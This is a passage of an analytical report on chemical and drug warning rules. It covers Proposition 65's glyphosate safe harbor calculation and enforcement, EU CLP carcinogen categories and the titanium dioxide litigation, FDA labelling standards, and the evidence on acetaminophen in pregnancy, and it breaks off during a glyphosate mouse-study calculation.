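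For a chemical that harms reproduction, the exempt amount, or safe harbor level, is the dose that had no observable effect, divided by 1,000. If that dose corresponds to 50 milligrams a day for a person, the safe harbor level is 50 micrograms a day. JECFA divided by 100 when it set the acceptable daily intake for aspartame, so California's margin is ten times as large.

OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) gives the full calculation for glyphosate. Among the experiments of adequate quality that IARC had discussed, OEHHA chose the one it considered most sensitive. Researchers had fed glyphosate to male mice for two years, in groups of 50, at daily doses of 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Four mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, and none of the other 150 did.

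OEHHA fitted a standard curve to these results. It gives the lifetime probability p of a tumour at a daily dose d:

p(d) = β₀ + (1 − β₀) × (1 − exp[−(β₁d + β₂d² + …)])

Here β₀ is the probability of a tumour without glyphosate, and the other coefficients describe how that probability rises with the dose. At very small doses the terms with d² and higher powers are negligible, so the extra risk is roughly proportional to the dose.

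Next, OEHHA estimated the dose at which the extra risk reaches 5 per cent. It used the lower end of the statistical range for that dose, which makes glyphosate look more potent. The published result implies a dose of about 557 milligrams per kilogram a day. Potency is the extra risk divided by the dose:

0.05 ÷ 557 = 0.0000897 per milligram per kilogram a day

One line of OEHHA's document prints this figure with an extra zero after the decimal point, but the calculation uses the correct value.

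To convert a mouse's potency to a person's, OEHHA multiplies by the fourth root of the ratio of their body weights. It assumes that a mouse weighs 0.03 kilograms and a person 70:

0.0000897 × (70 ÷ 0.03)^(1/4) = 0.0000897 × 6.95 = 0.00062

It then divides the permitted risk by this potency and multiplies by a person's weight:

(0.00001 ÷ 0.00062) × 70 = 1.129 milligrams a day

That is 1,129 micrograms, which OEHHA rounded to 1,100.

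If a million people took in 1,100 micrograms of glyphosate every day of their lives, this model would predict about 10 extra cancers, too few for any study to detect. For a 70-kilogram adult, that intake is more than 60,000 times lower, per kilogram of body weight, than the dose given to the four mice with tumours. OEHHA justified the model by citing IARC's conclusion that glyphosate can damage DNA. If glyphosate causes tumours only above some high dose, or does not cause cancer in people at all, the true number of extra cancers would be zero.

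The permitted risk of one in 100,000 is a policy choice. In *California Proposes Safe Level for Roundup More Than 100 Times Lower Than EPA Limit*, the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, argued for one in a million, the standard California applies to carcinogens in drinking water. It also wanted a further tenfold margin to protect children. Each change would divide the level by ten, so together they would lower it from 1,100 micrograms to 11. The group asked for no more than 10.

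OEHHA's *Summary of the Public Health Goal for Glyphosate*, which did not treat glyphosate as a carcinogen, proposed a goal of 1 milligram per litre of drinking water. Someone who drank two litres of water a day at that concentration would take in 2,000 micrograms of glyphosate, nearly twice the level that OEHHA later adopted under Proposition 65.

### Who has to prove that the exposure is small

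Proposition 65 puts part of the burden of proof on the business being sued, whereas in most lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove the case. Someone who sues over a missing warning must show that the business exposed people to a listed chemical, but the business must prove that the amount was not dangerous. According to a footnote in an OEHHA rulemaking document, no warning is required when the person responsible "can show" that the exposure poses no significant risk.

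This can be difficult even when OEHHA has set a level. The level is a daily intake, whereas a laboratory test measures how much of the chemical is in the product. To compare the two, the business must estimate how much of the product people use and how often. Suppose a serving of food contains 8 micrograms of a chemical, the safe harbor level is 4 micrograms a day, and people eat the food once every four days. Their intake is twice the level on the day they eat it, but half the level when averaged over the four days. Greenberg Traurig reports that a court has combined dozens of cases about cadmium, a toxic metal, to decide whether businesses may average exposure in this way.

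If OEHHA has not set a level, a business that wants the exemption must calculate one itself, using a derivation like the one for glyphosate. OEHHA acknowledged in its glyphosate proposal that some businesses may not be able to afford this.

### Private enforcers and the price of a missing warning

The Attorney General, local prosecutors, and private individuals and groups acting in the public interest can all enforce Proposition 65. According to the California Assembly's legislative analysis *AB 2577* (2026), a private enforcer must first give the business and the prosecutors 60 days' notice, with a certificate of merit and the facts that support it. If no prosecutor has taken up the case by then, the private enforcer may sue.

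Under this arrangement, private enforcers find violations that officials might miss. In January 2026, the seafood distributor PAFCO agreed to pay $248,000 in penalties, give the required warnings and reduce the lead and cadmium that enter its products during processing. Insurance Journal's *California Seafood Distributor Paying $248K for Prop 65 Violations* (2026) says that the Attorney General began investigating after private enforcers sent several notices about the company's products.

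However, enforcers' choice of targets may have little to do with the strength of the evidence. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds that grow on food, have met the evidence threshold and been on the list since the 1980s. According to Greenberg Traurig, nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025, and enforcers then sent about 60 in 2026.

Most of the money from settlements goes to lawyers. In 2019, attorneys' fees made up 76 per cent of the total and civil penalties 18 per cent, according to the California Attorney General's *2019 Summary of Settlements*. Under one settlement, described in a tentative ruling by Judge Lynne Hobbs (2024), the penalty would be $5,000, of which the state would receive $3,750, and the group that had sued would receive $86,250 in fees and costs. Its lawyers had recorded 112 hours at an average of about $733 an hour.

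The table below gives the number of settlements and their total value in four recent years. The 2017 figures come from the California Attorney General's *2017 Summary of Settlements*. The Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* page lists summaries only up to 2019, and the later figures come from the California Chamber of Commerce's *Proposition 65*, which cites the Attorney General's data. The Chamber is a business lobby that campaigns to change the law. Each average is the total value divided by the number of settlements.

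| Year | Settlements | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 688 | $25.8 million | $37,000 |
| 2019 | 898 | $29.8 million | $33,000 |
| 2022 | over 890 | over $26 million | about $29,000 |
| 2024 | over 1,300 | about $101 million | about $78,000 |

The total was $50.2 million in 2023, so it doubled in a year. The Chamber blames "bounty hunters" for the rise, but a few very large settlements could also have raised the 2024 total. The number of cases appears to have kept growing. The testing firm Bureau Veritas, in *CA Proposition 65* (2025), counted 192 settlements and judgments over lead in the second quarter of 2025 and 297 in the third. The percentages in its bulletins imply roughly 420 cases of all kinds in the second quarter and between 440 and 490 in the third, a faster pace than in 2024. Private enforcers had sent more than 2,600 notices by the time Greenberg Traurig wrote in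 2026, though many notices never lead to a settlement.

Given these sums, a business might put a warning on a product that does not need one, because Proposition 65 penalises missing warnings but not unnecessary ones. Suppose a manufacturer correctly believes that its product is below the safe harbor level. Laboratory tests and an expert's estimate of exposure would cost $20,000, while a printed warning would cost $1,000. If the manufacturer does neither, it faces a one-in-ten chance of a claim that it would settle for $78,000, an expected cost of $7,800. The warning is the cheapest option unless it drives away customers. Testing is the most expensive and would not prevent a lawsuit, though it would help the manufacturer defend itself.

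Settlements do not always produce a warning or reduce exposure. In a 2024 case against Bumble Bee Foods, the Attorney General objected that the settlement would let exposure to mercury rise without any warning to consumers. In a 2012 case about propane tanks, the Attorney General objected that the agreed warnings would never reach consumers. Courts approved both settlements.

The Attorney General sponsored a bill to give judges more control over private settlements, and it became law on 27 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2577*, 2026). The version the legislature considered in June required a judge to find that a settlement is in the public interest and provides a public benefit (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2577*, 2026). The judge would also have to find the attorneys' fees appropriate as well as reasonable. These requirements could block some settlements that serve only the lawyers, but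 they leave the burden of proof on the business.

### The coffee exemption

Coffee contains acrylamide, a listed carcinogen that forms when the beans roast. In 2010 the non-profit Council for Education and Research on Toxics sued Starbucks and other sellers for failing to warn about it. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled against the companies because they had not proved that they qualified for an exemption. The ruling meant that coffee sellers across California might have to post cancer warnings, two years after IARC had withdrawn its classification of coffee as a possible carcinogen.

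OEHHA responded by declaring in a regulation, in force since October 2019, that the listed carcinogens formed by roasting and brewing coffee pose no significant risk. It relied largely on IARC's 2016 review, which had found lower rates of some cancers among coffee drinkers. The companies then won the lawsuit, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2022.

OEHHA normally calculates a level for a single chemical, often from animal experiments, and applies it to every product. For the coffee exemption, it instead considered studies of people who consume the whole mixture, and it set no limit on the amount of acrylamide. Such studies are more relevant to a coffee drinker than tests of acrylamide on rodents, but few products have been studied so much. OEHHA also went further than IARC, which had not declared coffee safe. Acrylamide remains on the list for other foods, although a federal court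 barred warnings about it in food in 2025 and the state appealed, as National Law Review reported.

### Short-form warnings

The first Proposition 65 warnings, in 1988, usually stated only that a product contained a chemical that causes cancer or reproductive harm. OEHHA changed this wording in rules that took full effect in August 2018. The standard warning now has a yellow triangle, states that the product "can expose you to" a listed chemical, names at least one such chemical and refers readers to a state website.

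The 2018 rules also allowed a shorter version on the product itself, which could consist of the word "WARNING", the word "Cancer" and the website address. Businesses used it widely. It took up little space and did not have to name a chemical, so a company could print it without finding out which listed chemical its product contained.

OEHHA changed the rules for short-form warnings in December 2024. Under the new rules, which took effect in 2025, a short-form warning must name at least one chemical. Businesses have three years to change their labels, and online retailers get a further 60 days after a manufacturer notifies them of new wording. The rules also confirm that businesses may use the short form on food.

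The California Chamber of Commerce led 119 organisations in opposing the change. They argued that OEHHA lacked substantial evidence for it and that it would confuse businesses, cost them a great deal and expose them to more lawsuits. The new wording tells shoppers which chemical to look up, but a company can still name a chemical without measuring how much of it the product contains.

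## Warning on suspicion: EU chemical categories and US drug labels

California's courts have read Proposition 65 as a law about known carcinogens, so a chemical that IARC only suspects usually stays off the list. Two other regimes explicitly require warnings on weaker evidence. EU chemical law has a special label phrase for substances suspected of causing cancer, and US regulations require prescription drug labels to warn of a hazard before anyone has established that the drug causes it.

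### Cancer categories in the CLP Regulation

The CLP Regulation classifies carcinogens as known, presumed or suspected. Category 1A is for substances known to have the potential to cause cancer in people, mostly on evidence from human studies. Category 1B is for substances presumed to have that potential, mostly on evidence from animals. Category 2 is for suspected human carcinogens, where the evidence is not convincing enough for 1A or 1B. According to REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*, limited evidence from either people or animals can be enough for Category 2.

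The regulation uses IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence but attaches different consequences to them. The table below shows what the same evidence usually leads to at IARC, under CLP, and under Proposition 65 when California relies on IARC. It assumes there is no strong evidence about mechanisms.

| Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals | IARC | CLP | Proposition 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
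| Sufficient | Any | Group 1 | Category 1A | Listed |
| Limited | Sufficient | Group 2A | Category 1B | Listed |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Group 2B | Category 1B | Listed |
| Limited | Limited | Group 2B | Category 2, or 1B in some cases | Not listed |
| Inadequate | Limited | Group 3 | Category 2 | Not listed |

The EU has the lowest threshold of the three. A single experiment that produced tumours in one species can be enough for its "suspected" category, though IARC would call the same substance "not classifiable". The EU also uses stronger wording when animal evidence is sufficient and human evidence is inadequate. It calls the substance a presumed carcinogen, while IARC usually calls it a possible one.

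Assessors start from these grades and must then consider other facts that raise or lower their concern. These include whether tumours appeared in several species or organs, whether the animals' doses were so toxic that they distorted the result, and whether the mechanism applies to people. Assessors can also classify an untested substance if it closely resembles a known carcinogen. One example in the criteria is dyes related to benzidine, which share important breakdown products.

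### Label phrases and concentration limits

Substances in Categories 1A and 1B carry the signal word "Danger" and the phrase "May cause cancer". Category 2 substances carry "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer", according to CNRS (2025), the French national research centre. All three categories have the same pictogram. According to REACH Online's *Label elements for carcinogenicity*, the label must name the route of exposure if there is conclusive proof that only that route is dangerous. A supplier may therefore have to add "by inhalation" after the phrase.

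A buyer who reads "May cause cancer" cannot tell whether the evidence came from people or from rats, as with California's warning. She may also not realize that it is the stronger of the EU's two phrases, because "may cause" sounds tentative in everyday English. The EU uses it even for substances such as asbestos, where the human evidence is overwhelming.

Mixtures such as paints and glues need a cancer warning only above a certain concentration. The general limit is 0.1 per cent for a carcinogen in Category 1A or 1B, and 1 per cent for one in Category 2. The Commission can set a different limit for an individual substance, for instance if it is unusually potent. It chose not to do so for cobalt metal, so the general limit of 0.1 per cent applies (European Commission, 2020).

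Suppose a 10-kilogram bucket of paint contains 0.5 per cent of a Category 2 carcinogen, and a 50-gram tube of filler contains 2 per cent. The tube needs a cancer phrase and the bucket does not, even though the bucket holds 50 grams of the substance and the tube holds 1 gram. A concentration limit does not depend on how much anyone breathes or swallows, although it looks like an exemption for small exposures. It is easier to apply than California's safe harbor levels because a supplier needs only the recipe.

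### From a national proposal to a binding classification

Companies classify most substances themselves, but the EU can impose a single classification on all of them for carcinogens and some other serious hazards. The process usually starts when a national authority sends a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies can also make proposals, and since a 2024 revision of the law, the Commission can ask EU agencies to prepare them.

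ECHA publishes the proposal and invites comments. Its Committee for Risk Assessment, a panel of scientists nominated by the member states, then has up to 18 months to give an opinion. Despite the committee's name, its opinions on classification concern hazard rather than risk. The Commission drafts a regulation based on the opinion, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it. Once the regulation applies, every supplier in the EU must use the classification.

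An EU classification can take more than five years to get from proposal to compliance deadline. France proposed a cancer classification for the white pigment titanium dioxide in May 2016, and the committee adopted its opinion in September 2017. The Commission consulted the public on a draft in early 2019 and published the regulation in February 2020. Companies had until 1 October 2021 to comply.

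### Where precaution enters

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires environmental policy to be based on this principle, but the Treaty does not define it. The CLP Regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), is based instead on the Treaty article on the internal market and calls for a high level of protection of health and the environment. Its first article does not mention precaution, whereas the first article of REACH, the EU's main law on chemical safety, bases that law on precaution.

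EU courts have defined much of what the precautionary principle means. In a 1998 case about the export ban on British beef during the mad cow crisis, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. In 2002, judges rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic it made for animal feed, but added that a precautionary measure needs some scientific support and cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk.

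The CLP system builds in precaution mainly through its criteria. The drafters created a category for suspected carcinogens and allowed limited evidence to be enough for it. They also required more complete information to lower the level of concern than to raise it. If a few studies suggest that a chemical causes cancer and a few equally good ones suggest that it does not, this rule favours classification.

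The committee has less freedom when it chooses a category. It must apply the criteria, which contain no general instruction to pick the higher category when in doubt. But weighing mixed evidence takes judgement, and *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, an article about EU courts and scientific uncertainty, notes that some experts are more precautionary than others. Two members who agree about every study may still disagree about the category because one worries more about missing a hazard, so some of the policy choice is made within what looks like a scientific decision.

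Precaution has its largest practical effects through laws that use a classification to restrict products. REACH generally bars the sale to the public of listed substances in Categories 1A and 1B, and of mixtures that contain them above the concentration limit, but has no equivalent general ban for Category 2. Cosmetics law forbids even Category 2 substances unless the EU's scientific committee has found the use safe. A company that challenges a label may be more worried about losing the market for its product than about the warning itself.

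### Endocrine disruptors

In 2023 the EU extended its two-tier approach to endocrine disruptors, substances that harm an animal or its offspring by interfering with hormones. Category 1 covers known and presumed disruptors, and Category 2 covers suspected ones. For harm to people, the label phrases are "May cause endocrine disruption in humans" and "Suspected of causing endocrine disruption in humans". Parallel phrases cover harm to wildlife. The concentration limits are again 0.1 per cent for Category 1 and 1 per cent for Category 2.

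To classify a substance, assessors need evidence that it affects the hormone system, evidence that it causes harm, and a biologically plausible link between the two. Suppose a chemical blocks male hormones in cell tests, and male rats exposed to it before birth have malformed genitals. Assessors do not have to demonstrate each biochemical step between the blocked hormones and the malformations. They can put the substance in Category 1 if all this evidence is convincing, and in Category 2 if it is weaker. Serious doubt about whether the harm would occur in people is also a reason to choose Category 2.

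The 2023 rules required suppliers to classify new substances from May 2025, substances already on the market by 1 November 2026, and existing mixtures by May 2028. Manufacturers have tested their substances for cancer more often than for hormonal effects, so many chemicals could remain unlabelled simply because nobody has done the relevant experiments.

### Titanium dioxide

The dispute over titanium dioxide tested how much the EU must explain when it classifies a substance on suspicion. The pigment whitens paint, plastics, toothpaste and tablets. IARC placed it in Group 2B in 2006, after studies in which rats developed lung cancer from breathing large amounts of fine dust. France later proposed Category 1B, for inhalation only. The Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus on Category 2, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH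 v European Commission* (2022).

The Commission limited the classification to powder in which at least 1 per cent of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across, small enough to inhale. It added a note that the cancer hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to seriously impair the lungs' ability to clear particles. Manufacturers and users of the pigment, including several paint companies, asked the EU's General Court to annul the classification. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovenia intervened in support of the Commission.

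The most important evidence was a rat experiment that Uwe Heinrich and colleagues published in 1995. For two years, rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams of very fine titanium dioxide per cubic metre. Lung tumours, some of them benign, developed in 32 of 100 exposed rats, compared with 1 of 217 rats that breathed clean air. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference so large, so the argument was about the dose.

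Cells called macrophages keep the lungs clean by swallowing particles and carrying them away. When macrophages are too full, they slow down and eventually stop. Dust then accumulates, the lungs become inflamed, and rats can develop tumours, even from various dusts that are not especially poisonous. Toxicologists therefore give less weight to studies in which the animals' lungs were severely overloaded.

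To check whether the overload was acceptable, the committee estimated the volume of dust in the rats' lungs with a method known as the Morrow calculation. The volume depends on the dust's density:

volume = mass ÷ density

The committee calculated how full the rats' lungs were using the density of separate titanium dioxide particles. But very fine particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than solid material. Suppose the lungs contain 40 milligrams of dust. At a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, close to that of solid titanium dioxide, the dust takes up 10 cubic millimetres. At 1.6 milligrams per cubic millimetre, a possible density for clumps, it takes up 25. The committee could therefore have greatly underestimated how full the lungs were.

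### The annulment and the Advocate General's opinion

The General Court annulled the classification on 23 November 2022 for two reasons. First, it found that the committee's conclusion about the overload was implausible because the committee had ignored the clumping. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the Commission made the same error by accepting the committee's view of a study that was decisive for the classification.

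Second, the court held that titanium dioxide did not have the "intrinsic property to cause cancer", as the criteria require. It read the phrase literally, to mean a property that a substance has in and of itself. The danger arose only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The committee had described the hazard as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

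This second reason could exclude many substances from classification if later courts took it literally, because nearly every poison is harmless in a small enough quantity. A hazard classification is not supposed to depend on how much of a substance people will encounter. The court's better argument was that other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect, so the danger may come from small particles in general and have little to do with titanium dioxide.

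France and the Commission appealed. On 6 February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose advice to the Court of Justice is independent but not binding, recommended that it overturn the judgment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, quotes her view that "courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She thought the General Court had merely preferred its own choice of density to the committee's. In her view, the committee knew about the clumping, and its failure to explain its choice clearly did not mean it had overlooked the point. Judges could still intervene if the choice was scientifically impossible.

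Ćapeta also rejected the narrow reading of "intrinsic properties". She would include dangers that come from a substance's form, physical state or use, because leaving them out would weaken the protection the regulation is meant to provide. She objected to calling one study decisive, since the law requires a judgement on the weight of all the evidence.

Kila, whose law firm advises industry, replies that it is very hard to prove a scientific choice impossible. That seems right, because under Ćapeta's test a committee could choose a doubtful number without giving a reason, and the companies would have to show that no scientist could have defended it. The opposite danger is that companies that can afford experts will persuade judges to redo complicated calculations that the judges do not understand.

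### The judgment of 1 August 2025

The Court of Justice partly agreed with Ćapeta but upheld the annulment. It ruled that the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding the scientific question of whether the density value was appropriate. But the General Court was entitled to hold that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, because nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had taken clumping into account when it chose the value (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

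Ćapeta and the Court disagreed mainly about what to infer from the missing explanation. Ćapeta was willing to assume that a committee that knew about clumping had taken it into account. The Court required the committee's opinion to show this and held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse its absence. *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) quotes the passage in which the Court separates the lower court's error from its correct finding. The Court also accepted that one study can be decisive without breaking the weight-of-evidence rule.

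In the titanium dioxide judgment, the Court required the committee to show that it had considered a known problem with its most important study. It did not require proof that the dust causes cancer in people, or even certainty about the dust's density. UTS's *Court rulings increasingly demand scientific certainty but that's not always possible* (2025) raises a general concern that regulators will have to wait for proof that may be impossible to obtain, but this judgment does not go that far.

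The Court did not decide what "intrinsic properties" means. It said the General Court had discussed the issue only for completeness, so the answer could not change the outcome. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm on the winning side, says the General Court's narrow interpretation remains valid and in full effect. This is too confident, because the higher court neither approved nor rejected that interpretation, and another case could reopen it. The committee could now recalculate the overload, explain its reasoning and propose the same classification, but nobody knows whether the courts would accept that titanium dioxide meets the criterion.

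Antoine Bailleux, a legal scholar, thinks the Court reached the right result for a bad reason. The Court held that judges may check whether the committee considered clumping but may not decide how clumping affects the density. Bailleux objects that judges cannot fault a committee for overlooking a factor unless they have already decided that the factor is scientifically relevant. He also argues that the General Court had done almost exactly what the Court of Justice did on appeal, and that the higher court misdescribed the earlier judgment in order to criticise it.

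Bailleux would rather have judges admit that they sometimes review the science. They would step in only when a conclusion defies logic or departs from mainstream scientific opinion, and would defer to the experts when there is a real scientific controversy. This is more candid than the Court's approach, but it may not make hard cases easier, because judges would have to decide whether a controversy is real before they knew whether to defer. Bailleux considers the effect of clumping settled, for example, whereas Ćapeta treated the choice of density as scientifically uncertain. On the point the Court left open, Bailleux finds the General Court's argument about quantity unconvincing because it confuses hazard with risk, but he finds the comparison with other dusts more persuasive.

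The campaign group foodwatch calls the judgment contradictory and expects it to encourage further lawsuits. It also says companies refused for years to give ECHA adequate information about the very fine forms of titanium dioxide. If so, the ruling creates a bad incentive, because an industry could withhold data about its particles and later complain that the committee had misjudged them. A committee could partly protect itself by recording what data it asked for and what it assumed when it didn't receive them.

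The warning remained mandatory for almost three years after the first judgment. Appeals to the Court of Justice do not normally suspend a judgment, but under the Court's Statute the annulment of a regulation takes effect only when the appeal fails. Sellers therefore had to warn from October 2021 until August 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirms that the EU-wide cancer classification no longer applies. The annulment did not establish that the dust is harmless, and it is still unclear whether the labels warned of a real hazard.

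Titanium dioxide remains banned as a food additive in the EU. EFSA concluded in 2021 that it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU withdrew its approval the following year. *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification as "probably carcinogenic when inhaled"*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), describes the research on both DNA damage and cancer as inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence was enough to end the food use because EU law permits an additive only if it poses no safety concern. It is not enough to require a cancer label under CLP, because authorities must have positive evidence of a hazard before they can impose a classification.

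BfR's title also uses "probably", although the legal term for Category 2 is the weaker "suspected". If an official risk institute can confuse the two terms, shoppers are unlikely to distinguish them.

### The standard for US drug labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of most modern prescription drugs to add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. A causal relationship "need not have been definitely established". The 1979 version of the rule required only reasonable evidence of "an association". The FDA added the word "causal" in 2006.

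The word "causal" excludes some evidence. Suppose that people who take a new migraine drug have more strokes than people who do not. Migraine itself is linked to stroke, so this association may have nothing to do with the drug. The current rule requires some reason to think the drug is responsible, such as strokes becoming more common at higher doses or similar drugs being known to cause them. FDA guidance from 2011 suggests considering both of these points, along with how soon the harm follows treatment and whether it stops when the patient stops taking the drug. The agency has never defined "reasonable evidence" as a probability.

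Other parts of the label have different thresholds. A side effect belongs in the list of adverse reactions if there is "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it. A contraindication, which tells doctors never to give the drug to certain patients, requires a known hazard, not just a theoretical one. As evidence accumulates, a harm can therefore move from the adverse reactions list to a warning, and then to a contraindication. CLP wording progresses similarly from "suspected" to "may cause", but a drug label also describes benefits, and a doctor usually interprets it for the patient.

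The FDA's rule allows a warning before there is proof that the drug causes the harm, but a correlation alone is not enough. Manufacturers can often add or strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, if new information justifies it. The FDA has also cautioned that excessive warnings may discourage people from taking useful drugs or distract them from the most important dangers.

### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

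On 22 September 2025 the FDA announced that it had begun changing the label for acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, which Europeans call paracetamol. The agency said that use during pregnancy may be associated with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. In a letter to doctors, it acknowledged that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies had contrary findings. President Trump went further and told pregnant women not to take Tylenol.

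People buy most of these products without a prescription, so the prescription rule does not directly govern them. The FDA can order a safety change to the label of a nonprescription drug if it can reasonably expect the change to reduce a significant or unreasonable risk of serious harm. Current labels tell pregnant women to ask a health professional before use. The prescription standard is still a useful test of the proposal, because it is the FDA's clearest statement of how much evidence a drug warning needs.

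Under that standard, a warning requires evidence that gives a reasonable basis for thinking an association is causal, even if causation is unproven. Many critics of the announcement correctly replied that there was no proof that acetaminophen causes autism, but this did not settle whether the evidence was strong enough for a warning.

Some studies do find a strong association. Yuelong Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Cord Plasma Biomarkers of In Utero Acetaminophen Exposure With Risk of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Autism Spectrum Disorder in Childhood*, measured acetaminophen and its breakdown products in umbilical cord blood from 996 births in Boston. The odds of an autism diagnosis were about 3.6 times as high in the third of children with the highest levels as in the third with the lowest. A blood test doesn't rely on mothers remembering what they took. But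 the body clears the drug within about a day, so the test mainly detected doses taken around the time of birth and showed little about use earlier in the pregnancy.

Diddier Prada and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies of acetaminophen and child development in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders using the Navigation Guide methodology*. They reported that 27 found a link with a developmental disorder, and the FDA cited such work to support its announcement. Co-author Andrea Baccarelli had been a paid expert for families suing over the drug. A federal judge excluded his testimony as unreliable in 2023, and the families appealed. His role is a reason to read the review carefully, but it does not show that the review is wrong.

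A larger problem is that the 27 studies could share the same flaw. Women take acetaminophen for fevers, infections, migraines and chronic pain. These conditions, or genes that mothers pass to their children, might affect the chance of autism. If most studies fail to remove this confounding, more studies like them will not show whether the drug raises that chance.

Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability*, using Swedish records of nearly 2.5 million children. By age ten, about 15.3 in 1,000 exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 13.3 in 1,000 unexposed children. After the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, the rate among exposed children was still about 5 per cent higher.

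They then compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in the other. Siblings share a mother, half of their genes on average and usually a home, so comparing them removes much of the confounding. The association disappeared, with a rate for exposed children that was 2 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval from 7 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher). An increase of 4 per cent on the rate of 13.3 in 1,000 would mean about one extra diagnosis for every 2,000 exposed children.

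The Swedish study's records showed acetaminophen use in only 7.5 per cent of pregnancies, whereas surveys elsewhere have found that about half of pregnant women take it. If many children recorded as unexposed had been exposed, the comparison would tend to hide a real effect, and sibling studies are especially sensitive to such errors. The study therefore cannot rule out some effect, particularly from heavy use over many weeks.

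*Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio et al., 2026) combined the results of sibling comparisons and again found no increase in autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. Its estimate for autism was almost identical to the Swedish one, probably because the Swedish study supplied much of the data, so it is not strong independent confirmation. Still, the association tends to vanish when researchers control for family background, as one would expect if confounding had produced it. On the present evidence, a warning that acetaminophen may cause autism does not seem to meet the FDA's standard.

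A mistaken warning about acetaminophen could also do harm, because a pregnant woman who avoids the drug may leave a fever untreated or take something more dangerous. High fever in early pregnancy may endanger the fetus. In 2020 the FDA warned against using ibuprofen and similar painkillers from about the twentieth week of pregnancy, because they can damage the fetus's kidneys. By contrast, shoppers put off by a warning on white paint can usually buy another brand without any risk to their health.

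The FDA's announcement began a process but did not itself change any label. The next day, the European Medicines Agency said it saw no new evidence that would require changing its advice. Since 2019, the agency has recommended text for doctors saying that studies of child development after exposure to paracetamol in the womb are inconclusive. The text allows pregnant women to take the drug if needed, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time.

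## When expert bodies disagree: the evidence on glyphosate

Most of the warning laws described so far rely on an expert body's scientific findings. Their drafters have to decide what happens if a second body reviews much the same studies and reaches the opposite conclusion. This has happened with glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and probably the most heavily used weedkiller in the world.

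In March 2015 an IARC panel placed glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". According to IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate*, the panel found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA. The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. In a poster on the evaluation, Guyton (2016) attributed the animal grade to "rare tumours in adequate studies".

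Eight months later EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for any cancer category. In 2017 the EPA chose "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", the most reassuring of its five descriptors.

EU law uses IARC's definition of "sufficient evidence", so if the committee had accepted IARC's grade for the animal studies, glyphosate would normally have gone into Category 1B, with the phrase "May cause cancer". The committee did not even put it in the category for suspected carcinogens.

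The EPA usually explains the disagreement by saying that the two sides answered different questions. Its page *Glyphosate* says that IARC considers whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA considers the risk at real-world exposures. This explanation fits the 2016 review of glyphosate residues in food by a committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose conclusion is compatible with IARC's. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) reports that the committee could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but thought such doses irrelevant to food.

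The explanation does not work for the EU, because EFSA's conclusion and the committee's opinions were about hazard. EFSA and the committee disagreed with IARC about what the studies showed.

### Counting tumours in mice

The animal studies mattered most for California's warning, because IARC's "sufficient" grade for them was enough for a listing whatever the human studies showed.

One of the main experiments was the mouse study behind OEHHA's safe harbor level. Four of the 50 male mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, and none of the 150 others did. Statisticians can test such a result with a pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the undosed controls, or a trend test, which uses all the groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme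 less than 5 per cent of the time.

For the pairwise test, take the 50 mice on the highest dose and the 50 controls. If glyphosate has no effect, the four tumours could have appeared in any of these 100 mice, and the probability that all four were in the dosed group is:

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.059

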